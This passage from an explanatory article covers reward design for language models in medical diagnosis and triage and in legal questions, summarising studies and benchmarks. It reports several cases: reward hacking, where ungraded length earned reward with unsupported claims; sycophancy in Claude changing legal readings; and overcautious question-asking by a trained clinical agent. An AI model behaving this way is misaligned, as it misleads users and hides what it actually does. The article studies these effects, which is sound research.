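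They also trained a copy of the model on the same questions with only one accepted answer each. On a separate test for which people had written out the alternative answers, the model trained on sets had a recall of 43 percent and an F1 of 0.48, compared with 38 percent and 0.45 for the copy. The gain in recall is modest, but any loss of precision was too small to cancel it.

Free-text grading also rewards longer answers when it doesn't penalize wrong content. In *ConRub-Med*, versions trained without penalties for errors earned higher training rewards than the version trained with them (0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75) but scored lower on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). The researchers suspect that longer answers covered more of the grading criteria, sometimes with unsupported claims.

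### Partial credit for several correct options

Some exam questions ask for every correct option, so a reward for them needs a rule for scoring incomplete selections. In two papers on models that answer questions about images, a selection earns partial credit only if it contains no wrong option. *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for the exact set and 0.2 for an incomplete one. *SPR-128K* (2025) gives a reward equal to the share of the correct options selected.

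Suppose a question has two correct options. A model is certain of one, and its best guess at the other has probability *p* of being correct.

| Reward | Certain option only | Both options, on average | Adding the second pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set or nothing | 0 | *p* | *p* is above zero |
| 0.2 for an incomplete set | 0.2 | *p* | *p* is above 20% |
| Share of correct options | 0.5 | *p* | *p* is above 50% |
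| One point per correct option, no penalty | 1 | 1 + *p* | *p* is above zero |

More generous partial credit therefore encourages caution when a wrong choice cancels all credit. The rule in the last row, which is the Multi-Answer RL rule before its confidence penalty, encourages guessing.

Partial credit can also slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained a small model to satisfy two requirements at once. If the model starts out much more likely to produce half-correct responses than fully correct ones, a reward of 0.5 for each requirement can leave it stuck on the half-correct ones. But if it starts out satisfying one requirement far more often than the other, partial credit can work even where all-or-nothing rewards fail. The paper counts only fully correct responses as successes. That standard is too strict for diagnosis, where a doctor can use a list that contains two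 of three plausible conditions.

### Diagnoses recovered by a group of responses

A model can also cover several answers across separate responses. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, responses that name the same correct diagnosis share one point. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict the diagnoses at a hospital patient's next visit and compared several rewards from the same starting point. The table shows the share of recorded diagnoses that appeared among the model's top 30 predictions.

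| Training | Recall in top 30 |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 39.5% |
| Plus a full point for every correct response | 34.7% |
| Plus a shared point for repeated diagnoses | 40.3% |
| Plus a shared point and supervised training on all recorded diagnoses | 46.0% |

Rewarding each response separately made the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. The number of distinct correct diagnoses in a group of 16 responses rose from 2.2 to 2.9, then fell to 1.5 by step 100. With the shared point, it was still 2.9 at step 100. The two runs differed only in the reward, so this is strong evidence that rewarding one correct answer at a time can narrow the range of answers a model gives.

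On DDXPlus, by contrast, single-answer training improved coverage. This is probably because the hospital model had already learned from records with many diagnoses, so training could narrow the range it predicted, while the untrained Qwen3 had yet to learn the DDXPlus diagnoses. The hospital task also differs from a differential diagnosis, because a patient can have heart failure and diabetes at the same visit and both predictions would be right.

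### Sets with guaranteed coverage

Unlike these rewards, conformal prediction guarantees how often a set will contain the right answer, by letting the size of the set vary. It runs after training and needs a sample of cases with known answers.

Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90 percent of the time and has 99 patients with confirmed diagnoses. It looks up the probability the model gave to each patient's confirmed diagnosis and uses the 90th highest as a cutoff. A new patient's set includes every diagnosis with at least that probability. If new patients resemble the 99, on average at least 90 percent of the sets will contain the right diagnosis.

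Half of the hospital's patients might be like the college student, with a 95 percent chance of appendicitis, and half like the patients with the 50, 30 and 20 percent split. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the threshold is about 20 percent. Patients like the student get a set containing only appendicitis, and the others get all three diagnoses. If training has made the model give 98, 1 and 1 percent for everyone, the threshold falls to 1 percent and every patient gets all three. The guarantee still holds, but a doctor can no longer tell from the size of the set which patients have an uncertain diagnosis.

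The guarantee is an average over patients, so the sets could miss most ectopic pregnancies if these are rare enough. It also fails when the hospital's patients change.

Puri and colleagues point out that Multi-Answer RL trains a model to name the K most likely answers, however much probability they cover. A hospital could apply conformal prediction to the model's stated confidences, but only to choose among the answers the model lists. On the trivia questions, the model's three answers included the right one about 27 percent of the time, so no threshold applied to those sets could reach 90 percent coverage.

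## Weighing diagnostic errors by the harm they cause

A model's lists of possible diagnoses can include the correct one for 90 percent of patients and still omit the most dangerous disease for every patient who has it. A reward that counts all misses equally does not prevent this. Some researchers therefore argue that probability alone is the wrong target and that errors should be weighted by their consequences.

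Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, describe a 41-year-old woman who tells an online triage tool, which judges how urgently patients need care, that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain began suddenly as she lifted a suitcase and peaked within seconds, which are warning signs of bleeding around the brain. The tool doesn't ask how the pain began. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, mentions bleeding only when prompted, and recommends routine follow-up. A migraine may well be the best guess from what she said. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that safe triage differs from finding the best guess, because one catastrophic missed diagnosis outweighs many false alarms.

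### Treatment thresholds

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for how likely a disease must be before a doctor should act on it. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, explain it by comparing average costs. Let *p* be the chance that the patient has the disease. A false alarm costs *F*, the extra harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. A miss costs *M*, the extra harm of not treating someone who does. Treating costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and not treating costs *pM*. Treating is therefore better when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

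*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the action threshold is 50 percent. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that clinicians want to be almost certain of the cancer before giving it.

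The same rule applies to ordering a scan or sending someone to the emergency room. It has the same form as the threshold set by the penalty λ for wrong answers, but here the harm from a missed diagnosis depends on the disease.

### A list reward with harm weights

A reward for lists can apply this rule to each entry. Suppose a patient has chest pain (all numbers in this example are invented). The reward adds a harm weight if the patient has a listed condition and subtracts 0.5 for every entry. Angina is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart, and aortic dissection is a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

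| Condition | Probability | Harm weight | Average payment | After the 0.5 charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Muscle strain | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Angina | 0.09 | 20 | 1.80 | +1.30 |
| Aortic dissection | 0.01 | 100 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The best list is reflux, angina and dissection, which earns 2.00 on average. Muscle strain is 20 times as likely as dissection, but the list omits it because missing it does little harm. Under a single-key reward, the best policy is to answer reflux for every such patient.

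An entry is worth adding when its probability is more than 0.5 divided by its weight. This threshold is 50 percent for reflux and muscle strain, 2.5 percent for angina and 0.5 percent for dissection. It follows Pauker and Kassirer's rule. For dissection, a false alarm loses 0.5 and a miss forgoes 99.5, so the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 99.5), or 0.5 percent. An ordinary length penalty treats all entries alike, so it removes dangerous diagnoses along with trivial ones.

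Harm weights don't work if the model may give only one answer. Without the penalty, "reflux" would score 0.70 on average, "dissection" 1.00 and "angina" 1.80, so the model would tell every patient with these symptoms that they have angina.

The scoring formula also has to preserve the weights. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of medical consultation systems, weights each correct diagnosis by severity, reduces that weight if the diagnosis is lower on the list, and divides the total by the best possible score for that patient. The weights matter only when a patient has several accepted diagnoses. If there is only one, its weight is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, so missing a dissection lowers the average score no more than missing reflux does.

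### How current models handle unequal costs

If models already adjusted their answers to the harm each kind of error causes, a doctor could state those harms in the prompt. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested this on four open models with the records of 768 women. They asked each model to rate a woman's risk of diabetes as high or low and told it how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, or the reverse. The ratios went up to 20 to 1 in each direction, and the researchers stated them in three wordings.

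Raising the weight of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push the ratings toward "high", and raising the weight of a false alarm by as much should push them toward "low". The ratings shifted both ways in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Those two combinations used the larger models, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and neither shifted its ratings both ways when the researchers paraphrased the instruction.

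A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal activity which error the prompt described as worse, and could estimate the patient's risk about as accurately as conventional statistical models. But the harm described in the prompt had little consistent influence on the models' answers. All four models date from 2024 and answered in a single word without reasoning, so newer reasoning models may do better.

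Another test shows how accuracy can hide dangerous errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) contains 200 fictional cases of feverish illness based on patterns in 1,200 real visits to Nigerian clinics. For each case, a model decides whether to treat the patient at the clinic, refer them to a hospital that day or refer them immediately. The benchmark penalizes errors as follows.

| Correct decision | Model treats at clinic | Model refers today | Model refers now |
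|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at clinic | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

The average charge per patient is the expected deployment cost. The last column below is calculated from these charges and the published error counts. Its ranges allow for needless referrals of either urgency.

| Policy | Accuracy | Emergencies referred now | Patients referred needlessly | Average cost |
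|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 100 of 100 | 19 of 40 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 68% | 100 of 100 | 9 of 40 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46% | 23 of 100 | 2 of 40 | 3.8 |
| Always refer now | 50% | 100 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 1.2 |

The smallest model never kept an emergency patient at the clinic, so it scored 100 percent on the benchmark's older safety measure. But it gave 77 of the 100 emergencies a less urgent referral than they needed, which could be fatal in meningitis or sepsis. Llama 3.3 was the most accurate model, but Claude's errors received lower penalties because it rarely underestimated urgency. Gabriel and Olawuyi report much higher average penalties for these two models, 1.86 for Llama 3.3 and 1.91 for Claude, and rank Llama first. Their penalty weights and error counts don't support those figures.

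A model can also treat a case as less urgent when it settles on a likely but less alarming diagnosis. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three models the same account of two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and gender. These symptoms suggest raised pressure in the skull, which needs urgent investigation whatever the cause. The table gives the percentage of 30 replies in which the model sent the patient to the emergency room.

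| Model | Woman, 25 | Man, 25 | Woman, 38 | Man, 38 | Either, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7 | 67 | 73 | 93 | 100 |

Wong attributes the gap to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is raised pressure in the skull without a tumor or other known cause and mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini diagnosed it in every woman aged 25 or 38, and less often in men. The diagnosis is a reasonable first guess for these women, but the condition can cause permanent vision loss, and a tumor is still possible.

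The models' diagnoses can't fully explain their triage advice. Claude diagnosed the condition in 87 percent of the 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency room. Gemini's diagnosis for 26 of the 30 youngest women also mentioned a mass, lesion or tumor, yet it sent none of them there. A list reward would have given Gemini credit for that mention, so a reward for safe triage also has to score the recommended action. Wong tested only one set of symptoms and had no doctors' decisions for comparison. Many of the replies that recommended a doctor's appointment also recommended prompt evaluation.

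Other results are more favorable. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), the four best language-model setups never rated an emergency two or more levels too low, while conventional classifiers did so for about 7 or 8 of the 26 emergencies. With so few emergencies, though, zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11 percent. *ELICITED* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency, so a hospital could use that confidence to decide which cases a nurse should check. Some other models in the same benchmark showed no such drop in confidence.

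### Training with unequal penalties

In *Beyond Information Seeking*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test of using harm weights in training. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to choose which question to ask next about synthetic DDXPlus patients, each with one of nine overlapping conditions. A separate, fixed statistical classifier estimated the probability of each condition and made the diagnosis. The penalty was 1 for missing the mildest condition, 3 for missing the most severe, and 0.5 for abstaining.

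For each possible question, a program calculated how much the answer would reduce the expected harm from diagnostic errors, averaged over the answers the patient might give. Supervised training then taught the model to ask the question that reduced this harm most. One comparison model learned from the questions that most reduced uncertainty, and another from those that most reduced the expected number of errors, counting all errors equally.

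| Questions chosen to reduce | Accuracy | Severe conditions missed | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 91.1% | 6.5% | 2.2 |
| Errors, all equal | 91.3% | 6.9% | 2.5 |
| Errors, weighted by severity | 93.1% | 4.4% | 2.3 |

In one training run, the severity-weighted model missed the diagnosis in 29 of the 667 test patients with severe conditions, compared with 46 when all errors counted equally. Over three runs, it missed 4.6 percent of severe conditions, against 6.5 percent for the model trained to reduce uncertainty. Accuracy also rose, probably because two thirds of the test patients counted as severe, so the weights favored most of them. In the chest-pain example, by contrast, only one patient in 100 has the most dangerous condition.

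*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on emergency department records with a larger penalty for underestimating urgency than for overestimating it. The penalty also grows with each level of error. If the penalties were 2 and 1 per level, rating a level 2 patient as level 4, which is less urgent, would carry a penalty of 4, and the reverse error would carry a penalty of 2. The model can also defer a case to a person, with a separate penalty if it defers too often.

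Some rewards cover urgency and treatment as well as diagnosis. *MamaReason* (2026) adds up scores for diagnosis, critical findings, urgency and management. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on simulated psychiatric interviews, with a reward that covered diagnosis, communication and safety. In 256 conversations designed to provoke unsafe behavior, the trained model underestimated an acute risk in 12.9 percent, down from 30.5 percent before training, and missed warning signs in 6.2 percent, down from 10.9 percent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the safety part of the reward. The trained model also took a median of 60 turns to interview psychiatrists who played patients, compared with 8 for the original.

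Rubrics can penalize harm with negative points. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, comes with grading criteria written by physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score is the total points for all criteria that apply, divided by the total positive points available, so a harmful reply can score below zero.

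*OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes a question from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for advice on posture and relieving the strain, and 6 for advice to text less. It loses 5 if it doesn't recommend seeking professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop. On these three criteria, a reply that gives all the advice but omits this recommendation scores (15 − 5)/15, or 67 percent.

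Physicians can penalize a dangerous omission more heavily than less harmful errors. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes a woman with severe mood swings a month after giving birth. Under two separate criteria, an answer gains 10 points for telling her when to contact emergency services and loses 10 for failing to, a difference of 20 points. The original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 left out the advice, and the version trained with rubrics included it. The developers chose this example to illustrate an improvement, so it doesn't show how often the training helps.

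The point scale limits how much one danger can count. If points are whole numbers, two criteria for the same omission can outweigh a one-point criterion by at most 20 to 1, far below 99 to 1.

### False alarms and needless tests

A reward that penalizes misses heavily makes the penalty for false alarms small by comparison. If a model lists dissection for 100 patients like the one in the example, and a doctor scans them all, 99 of the scans find no dissection. Scans expose patients to radiation and can delay care for others.

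If the weights are extreme enough, a fixed rule can do better than a model. Gabriel and Olawuyi tried a version of their penalties in which keeping an emergency patient at the clinic counted as 50 and a needless referral carried only a small penalty. The rule "always refer now" had the lowest penalty of all, 0.70, compared with 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models can also be overcautious without any weights. When Liu, Ding and colleagues didn't mention penalties, all four models rated more than half of the women who didn't have diabetes as high risk.

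*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* found a similar trade-off in simulated emergency cases. One training method rewarded information gathering separately from the final decision. At its best point, it doubled the share of high-risk cases in which at least one of 12 attempts was close to ideal, but the test included only two high-risk cases. Among harmless cases, the same share fell from 48 to 4 percent because the model kept asking unnecessary questions.

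### Who sets the weights

Changing the weights can change the best answer. If the harm weight for dissection were 40 instead of 100, listing it would lose 0.10 on average, and the best list would omit it. Gabriel and Olawuyi call their weights illustrative. When they heavily penalized needless urgent referrals, to protect crowded hospitals, the small Llama model scored best even though it had delayed 77 of 100 emergencies.

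The weights depend on values as well as medical facts. Nixon and colleagues note that the harms of a decision can be medical, financial or psychological, and that they differ between patients. They think few doctors use Pauker and Kassirer's rule mainly because it requires putting a number on every harm. They propose rearranging the rule so that a doctor only has to calculate (1 − *p*)/*p* and judge whether a miss is at least that many times as bad as a false alarm.

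Nixon and colleagues consider a healthy 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. She has about a 6 percent chance of developing a symptomatic infection, so antibiotics make sense only if undertreating her is at least about 16 times as bad as overtreating her. They judge that it isn't, partly because needless antibiotics encourage resistance, and they recommend waiting. A doctor can make that judgment without an exact figure, but whoever designs a training reward must choose a number in advance, and the reward then applies it to every patient.

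Developers could train the model only to report accurate probabilities, as Che and colleagues recommend for abstention, and let each hospital set its own weights for the harm of each error. Results from Liu, Ding and colleagues suggest applying those weights outside the model, because stating them in the prompt may have no effect or the wrong one.

### When the dangerous diagnosis is almost never the key

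Even with agreed weights, the training signal for a rare disease is very noisy. In the chest-pain example, listing dissection loses 0.5 for the 99 patients out of 100 who don't have it and gains 99.5 for the one who does. The average gain is 0.5, but the results vary so much that it would take about 1,600 such patients to distinguish it reliably from zero. In a training round with 64 of these patients, there is a 53 percent chance that none has a dissection, in which case listing it only lowers the score.

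GRPO makes this worse because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of dissection, and four of eight sampled lists include it but the lists are otherwise identical. If the patient doesn't have it, those four get an advantage of −1. If the patient does, they get +1, whether the harm weight is 100 or 10,000. The average advantage is 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so training removes dissection from the lists even though including it raises the expected reward. Without the division, the average would be +0.25. A developer could therefore choose the weights carefully and still train a model to leave out the most dangerous condition.

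The experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* are consistent with this. The reward gave each decision a value that depended on the patient's true condition and subtracted 0.03 for each question asked. This reward already accounts for harm. The table shows the results of training the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on it with GRPO. For the refill task, which asks whether to renew a prescription, the model had supervised training first.

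| Task and stage | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis, before GRPO | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Emergency diagnosis, after GRPO | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Prescription refill, before GRPO | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Prescription refill, after GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

In both tasks, the overall reward rose while results on high-risk cases got worse, because the model learned to ask fewer questions. A bonus for questions that reduced uncertainty kept the high-risk reward near its original level in the diagnosis task (0.157) but not in the refill task (0.043). These numbers are imprecise because the tests included only two high-risk diagnosis cases and seven high-risk refill cases. In addition, no clinician had checked the values used in the reward.

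Li and colleagues avoided much of the noise by calculating expected harm from probabilities instead of rewarding the model based on each patient's actual diagnosis. Listing dissection would then score +0.5 for every patient in the example. But this approach needs accurate probabilities for rare conditions, which the Brier score does little to ensure. If the true chance of dissection is 1 percent and a model estimates 0.1 percent, the average penalty for the mistake is only 0.009², or about 0.00008. Yet the error lowers the expected reward for listing dissection from 1.00 to 0.10, which is less than the 0.5 deduction, so the list would omit it.

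## Whether a legal question has one right answer

No test can settle whether an Ohio employer's non-compete agreement is reasonable in the way that surgery can settle a diagnosis. A court can rule on the question, and a later court can disagree. Legal philosophers have long argued about whether such a question has a correct answer before a court rules. Which side is right affects what a model learns when training rewards it for matching the ruling.

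### A settled core and a debatable edge

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the British legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it. He called the debatable cases around this core the penumbra.

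In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the result from the rule, because someone first has to decide whether the word applies. Hart thought this decision could still be sound if it drew on some idea of what the law ought to be. In his later book, *The Concept of Law*, he held that judges need discretion in hard cases and that lawmakers often have good reasons to use general terms, according to a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a parallel from street design, where removing some markings and signals can make drivers slow down and watch for pedestrians.

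The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. His example was a war memorial made from a truck in perfect working order. People would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes the core, and that he probably had little objection to the penumbra.

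### Dworkin's case for a right answer

Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and very few legislators had thought about it. Dworkin argues that the question may still have a right answer, just as Richard III either murdered the princes or didn't, even though historians disagree about it.

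Someone could argue that a contract can be neither valid nor invalid. A law could create such a category, for example by letting judges choose whether to enforce contracts signed by people aged 16 to 20. Dworkin replies that lawyers don't ordinarily treat validity this way. In his view, the concept of a valid contract connects the facts of a case to a judge's duty, which is either to enforce the contract or to refuse to.

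Someone could also claim that sometimes neither "valid" nor "not valid" is true, just as a man at the border of middle age may be neither clearly middle-aged nor clearly not. Dworkin rejects several arguments for this, including one based on the vagueness of legal words. He concludes that if any legal questions lack a right answer, they are extremely rare in a mature legal system.

Dworkin's judge looks for the right answer in the principles that best fit and justify the community's law as a whole. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, explains that this makes legal argument a form of moral and political argument, so the theory depends on most questions of value having right answers. Anyone who doubts that they do has a reason to doubt Dworkin's thesis.

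### Pervasive indeterminacy and easy cases

The critical legal scholars, who formed an American movement in the 1970s and 1980s, thought Hart had underestimated how much of the law is uncertain. They argued that the law contains opposing principles, such as freedom of contract and protection of the weaker party, so a skilled lawyer can usually build a respectable argument for either side. On this view, a judge's politics influence many decisions beyond the obviously hard ones.

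Hart had already answered a similar claim by the American legal realists of the 1930s, who doubted that courts decide cases by logic. According to a summary from Pomona College, he thought they exaggerated, because most laws apply clearly enough that people can follow them without much trouble.

Court cases are also a misleading sample of legal questions. An employer and an employee who can both predict the ruling have little reason to pay for a lawsuit, and the loser of a clear case has little reason to appeal. Indeterminacy could therefore be common in published decisions but rare in everyday legal advice. A critical legal scholar could reply that easy cases are easy only because judges share a political outlook. Even if so, the rulings would still be predictable, and someone who wants advice mostly needs a prediction.

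### What an answer key would record

On all three views, a single answer key works for easy questions. California's statute voids ordinary employment non-competes, for example, and a model can learn that rule much as it learns the antidote for acetaminophen poisoning. For hard questions, the meaning of the answer key depends on the view.

| View | What the key records in a hard case | What "70 percent confident" means |
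|---|---|---|
| Hart | A choice that the law didn't dictate | A forecast of how courts will choose |
| Dworkin | A court's attempt at the best interpretation, which may be mistaken | The chance that this interpretation is right |
| Critical legal scholars | One vote among several possible ones | A forecast that depends largely on who the judges are |

If Dworkin is right, it is reasonable to reward the answer in the key, but some keys are wrong, so a model occasionally loses credit for agreeing with a dissenting judge who had the better argument. If Hart is right, the reward trains a model to predict judges' choices. But once a higher court has ruled, its choice binds the courts below it, and the key becomes a correct statement of the law in those courts.

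On the third view, the answer key depends partly on chance. Suppose 60 percent of a court's judges would side with the employee, and the court assigns three judges at random. The employee wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 percent. As in the appendicitis example, a model rewarded for matching a single key does best by always giving the same answer, here "employee", even though about a third of such panels would rule for the employer.

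Models can predict court decisions to some degree. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual performance measures overstated their ability.

### Five hundred questions that divided judges

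Virginia's highest court once removed a judge who had settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) argue that leading models also decide hard legal questions partly by chance. They collected 500 decisions in which a three-judge panel of a US federal appeals court had split two to one, leaving out lawsuits based on state law because it varies by state.

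The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with changed names and no hint of who had won. For each case, they asked each of three models 20 times which party should prevail. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers didn't all name the same party.

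| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

All three models date from 2024. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14, but its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was expected. They can't say why the other three models varied at temperature zero. One possible cause is that a company's servers add numbers in a different order from one call to the next.

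The definition of instability is strict. A model that favors one party 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of giving at least one contrary answer in 20 calls, which is enough to count as unstable. Many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were mild cases like this.

The agreement figures are little better than chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report a margin of error of one point, which assumes that all 10,000 calls to a model are independent. The 20 answers to a question mostly agree, so the real margin is closer to four points.

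Near-chance agreement with the majority doesn't show that the models reason badly, though. If 60 percent of judges favor the employee and a random panel splits two to one, the majority favors the employee 60 percent of the time. Even a model that knew every judge's leanings would match the majority in only 60 percent of such cases, and less often when judges are more evenly divided. The summaries also presented both sides as equally strong, which probably removed some of what had persuaded the majority. The models agreed with one another 70 to 79 percent of the time, perhaps because the summaries tilted toward one side or because the models had similar training.

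A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary". The limit passed this test in some of the models' runs and failed it in others. Hart would expect two sound arguments for opposite results in the penumbra. Dworkin would say that one of them must be mistaken, even if experts can't agree which.

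### How easily an advocate persuades a model

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on 15 split decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Three of the four and several other models then acted as judges, reading the facts and one argument per side. Each advocate argued both sides at random, so it should have won about half the time if its skill made no difference.

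The table shows five of the 20 model setups that acted as judges. The second column shows how often a judge repeated its usual answer without seeing arguments. The third shows the stronger advocate's share of wins in the most unequal pairing. The fourth shows how often reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the result. For the last column, the judge first decided without arguments, then read a single argument for the other side.

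| Judge | Usual answer repeated | Stronger advocate wins | Order changes result | One argument changes result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro except in the third column) | 92% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 92% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 72% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

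The newer large models were fairly consistent when the question stayed the same, but less consistent when only the order of the parties changed, which has no legal significance. GPT-5 nano's other results suggest that it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones and was partly answering at random, so its result in the third column may not show that it was hard to persuade.

Claude also changed its answer 55 percent of the time when the opposing argument replied to its own earlier decision, compared with 11 percent when it saw the argument without that decision. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An employee who objects to Claude's reading of a non-compete might therefore get it to change that reading.

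Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should listen to both sides and may change position after hearing a good argument. Suttle and Lillis found signs that legal content mattered. In all eight pairings, an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often than a copy of itself that hadn't, usually by a small margin. But the models judging the arguments also responded to something besides legal content. They found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on the stronger argument in only 100 of 180 pairs.

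Claude consistently favored one party in 13 of the 15 cases, and that party had won the actual case in six of those 13. These are too few cases to tell whether Claude had moderate skill or none. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to rely on authoritative but false legal information when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

### What counts as landscaping

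Some judges have asked chatbots what ordinary words mean. One US insurance case was about whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning, reasoning that they had learned from an enormous range of everyday writing.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 insurance disputes. They worded each question nine ways, all of which should lead to the same conclusion. For instance, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the contractor was *not* covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model's answers included both "covered" and "not covered".

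That total overstates the problem for the best of these models. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some of the inconsistency comes from the models' trouble with negation, which has little to do with law. The models were older, and none of them reasoned before answering.

Consistency could also be misleading. With the plainest wording, six of the models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the disputes, whatever the policy said. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with the judgments of 1,338 people and found a correlation that was at best moderate and varied with the wording. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein also conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

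### Varying answers and stated doubt

Variation in a model's answers between runs doesn't show users that a question is close. Suppose 20 employees with identical contracts ask the same model whether their non-compete is enforceable, and it confidently answers yes to 14 and no to six. Each employee sees only one answer and has no reason to suspect that the question is close. Explaining to all 20 that courts divide on the point, and why, would be perfectly consistent and much more useful.

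Someone with access to the model could measure how much its answers vary by asking the same question repeatedly, but this variation was a poor sign of difficulty in the 500 split decisions. Every question had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times to almost nine in ten of them. All three models gave inconsistent answers to only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance, so most of the instability was specific to each model.

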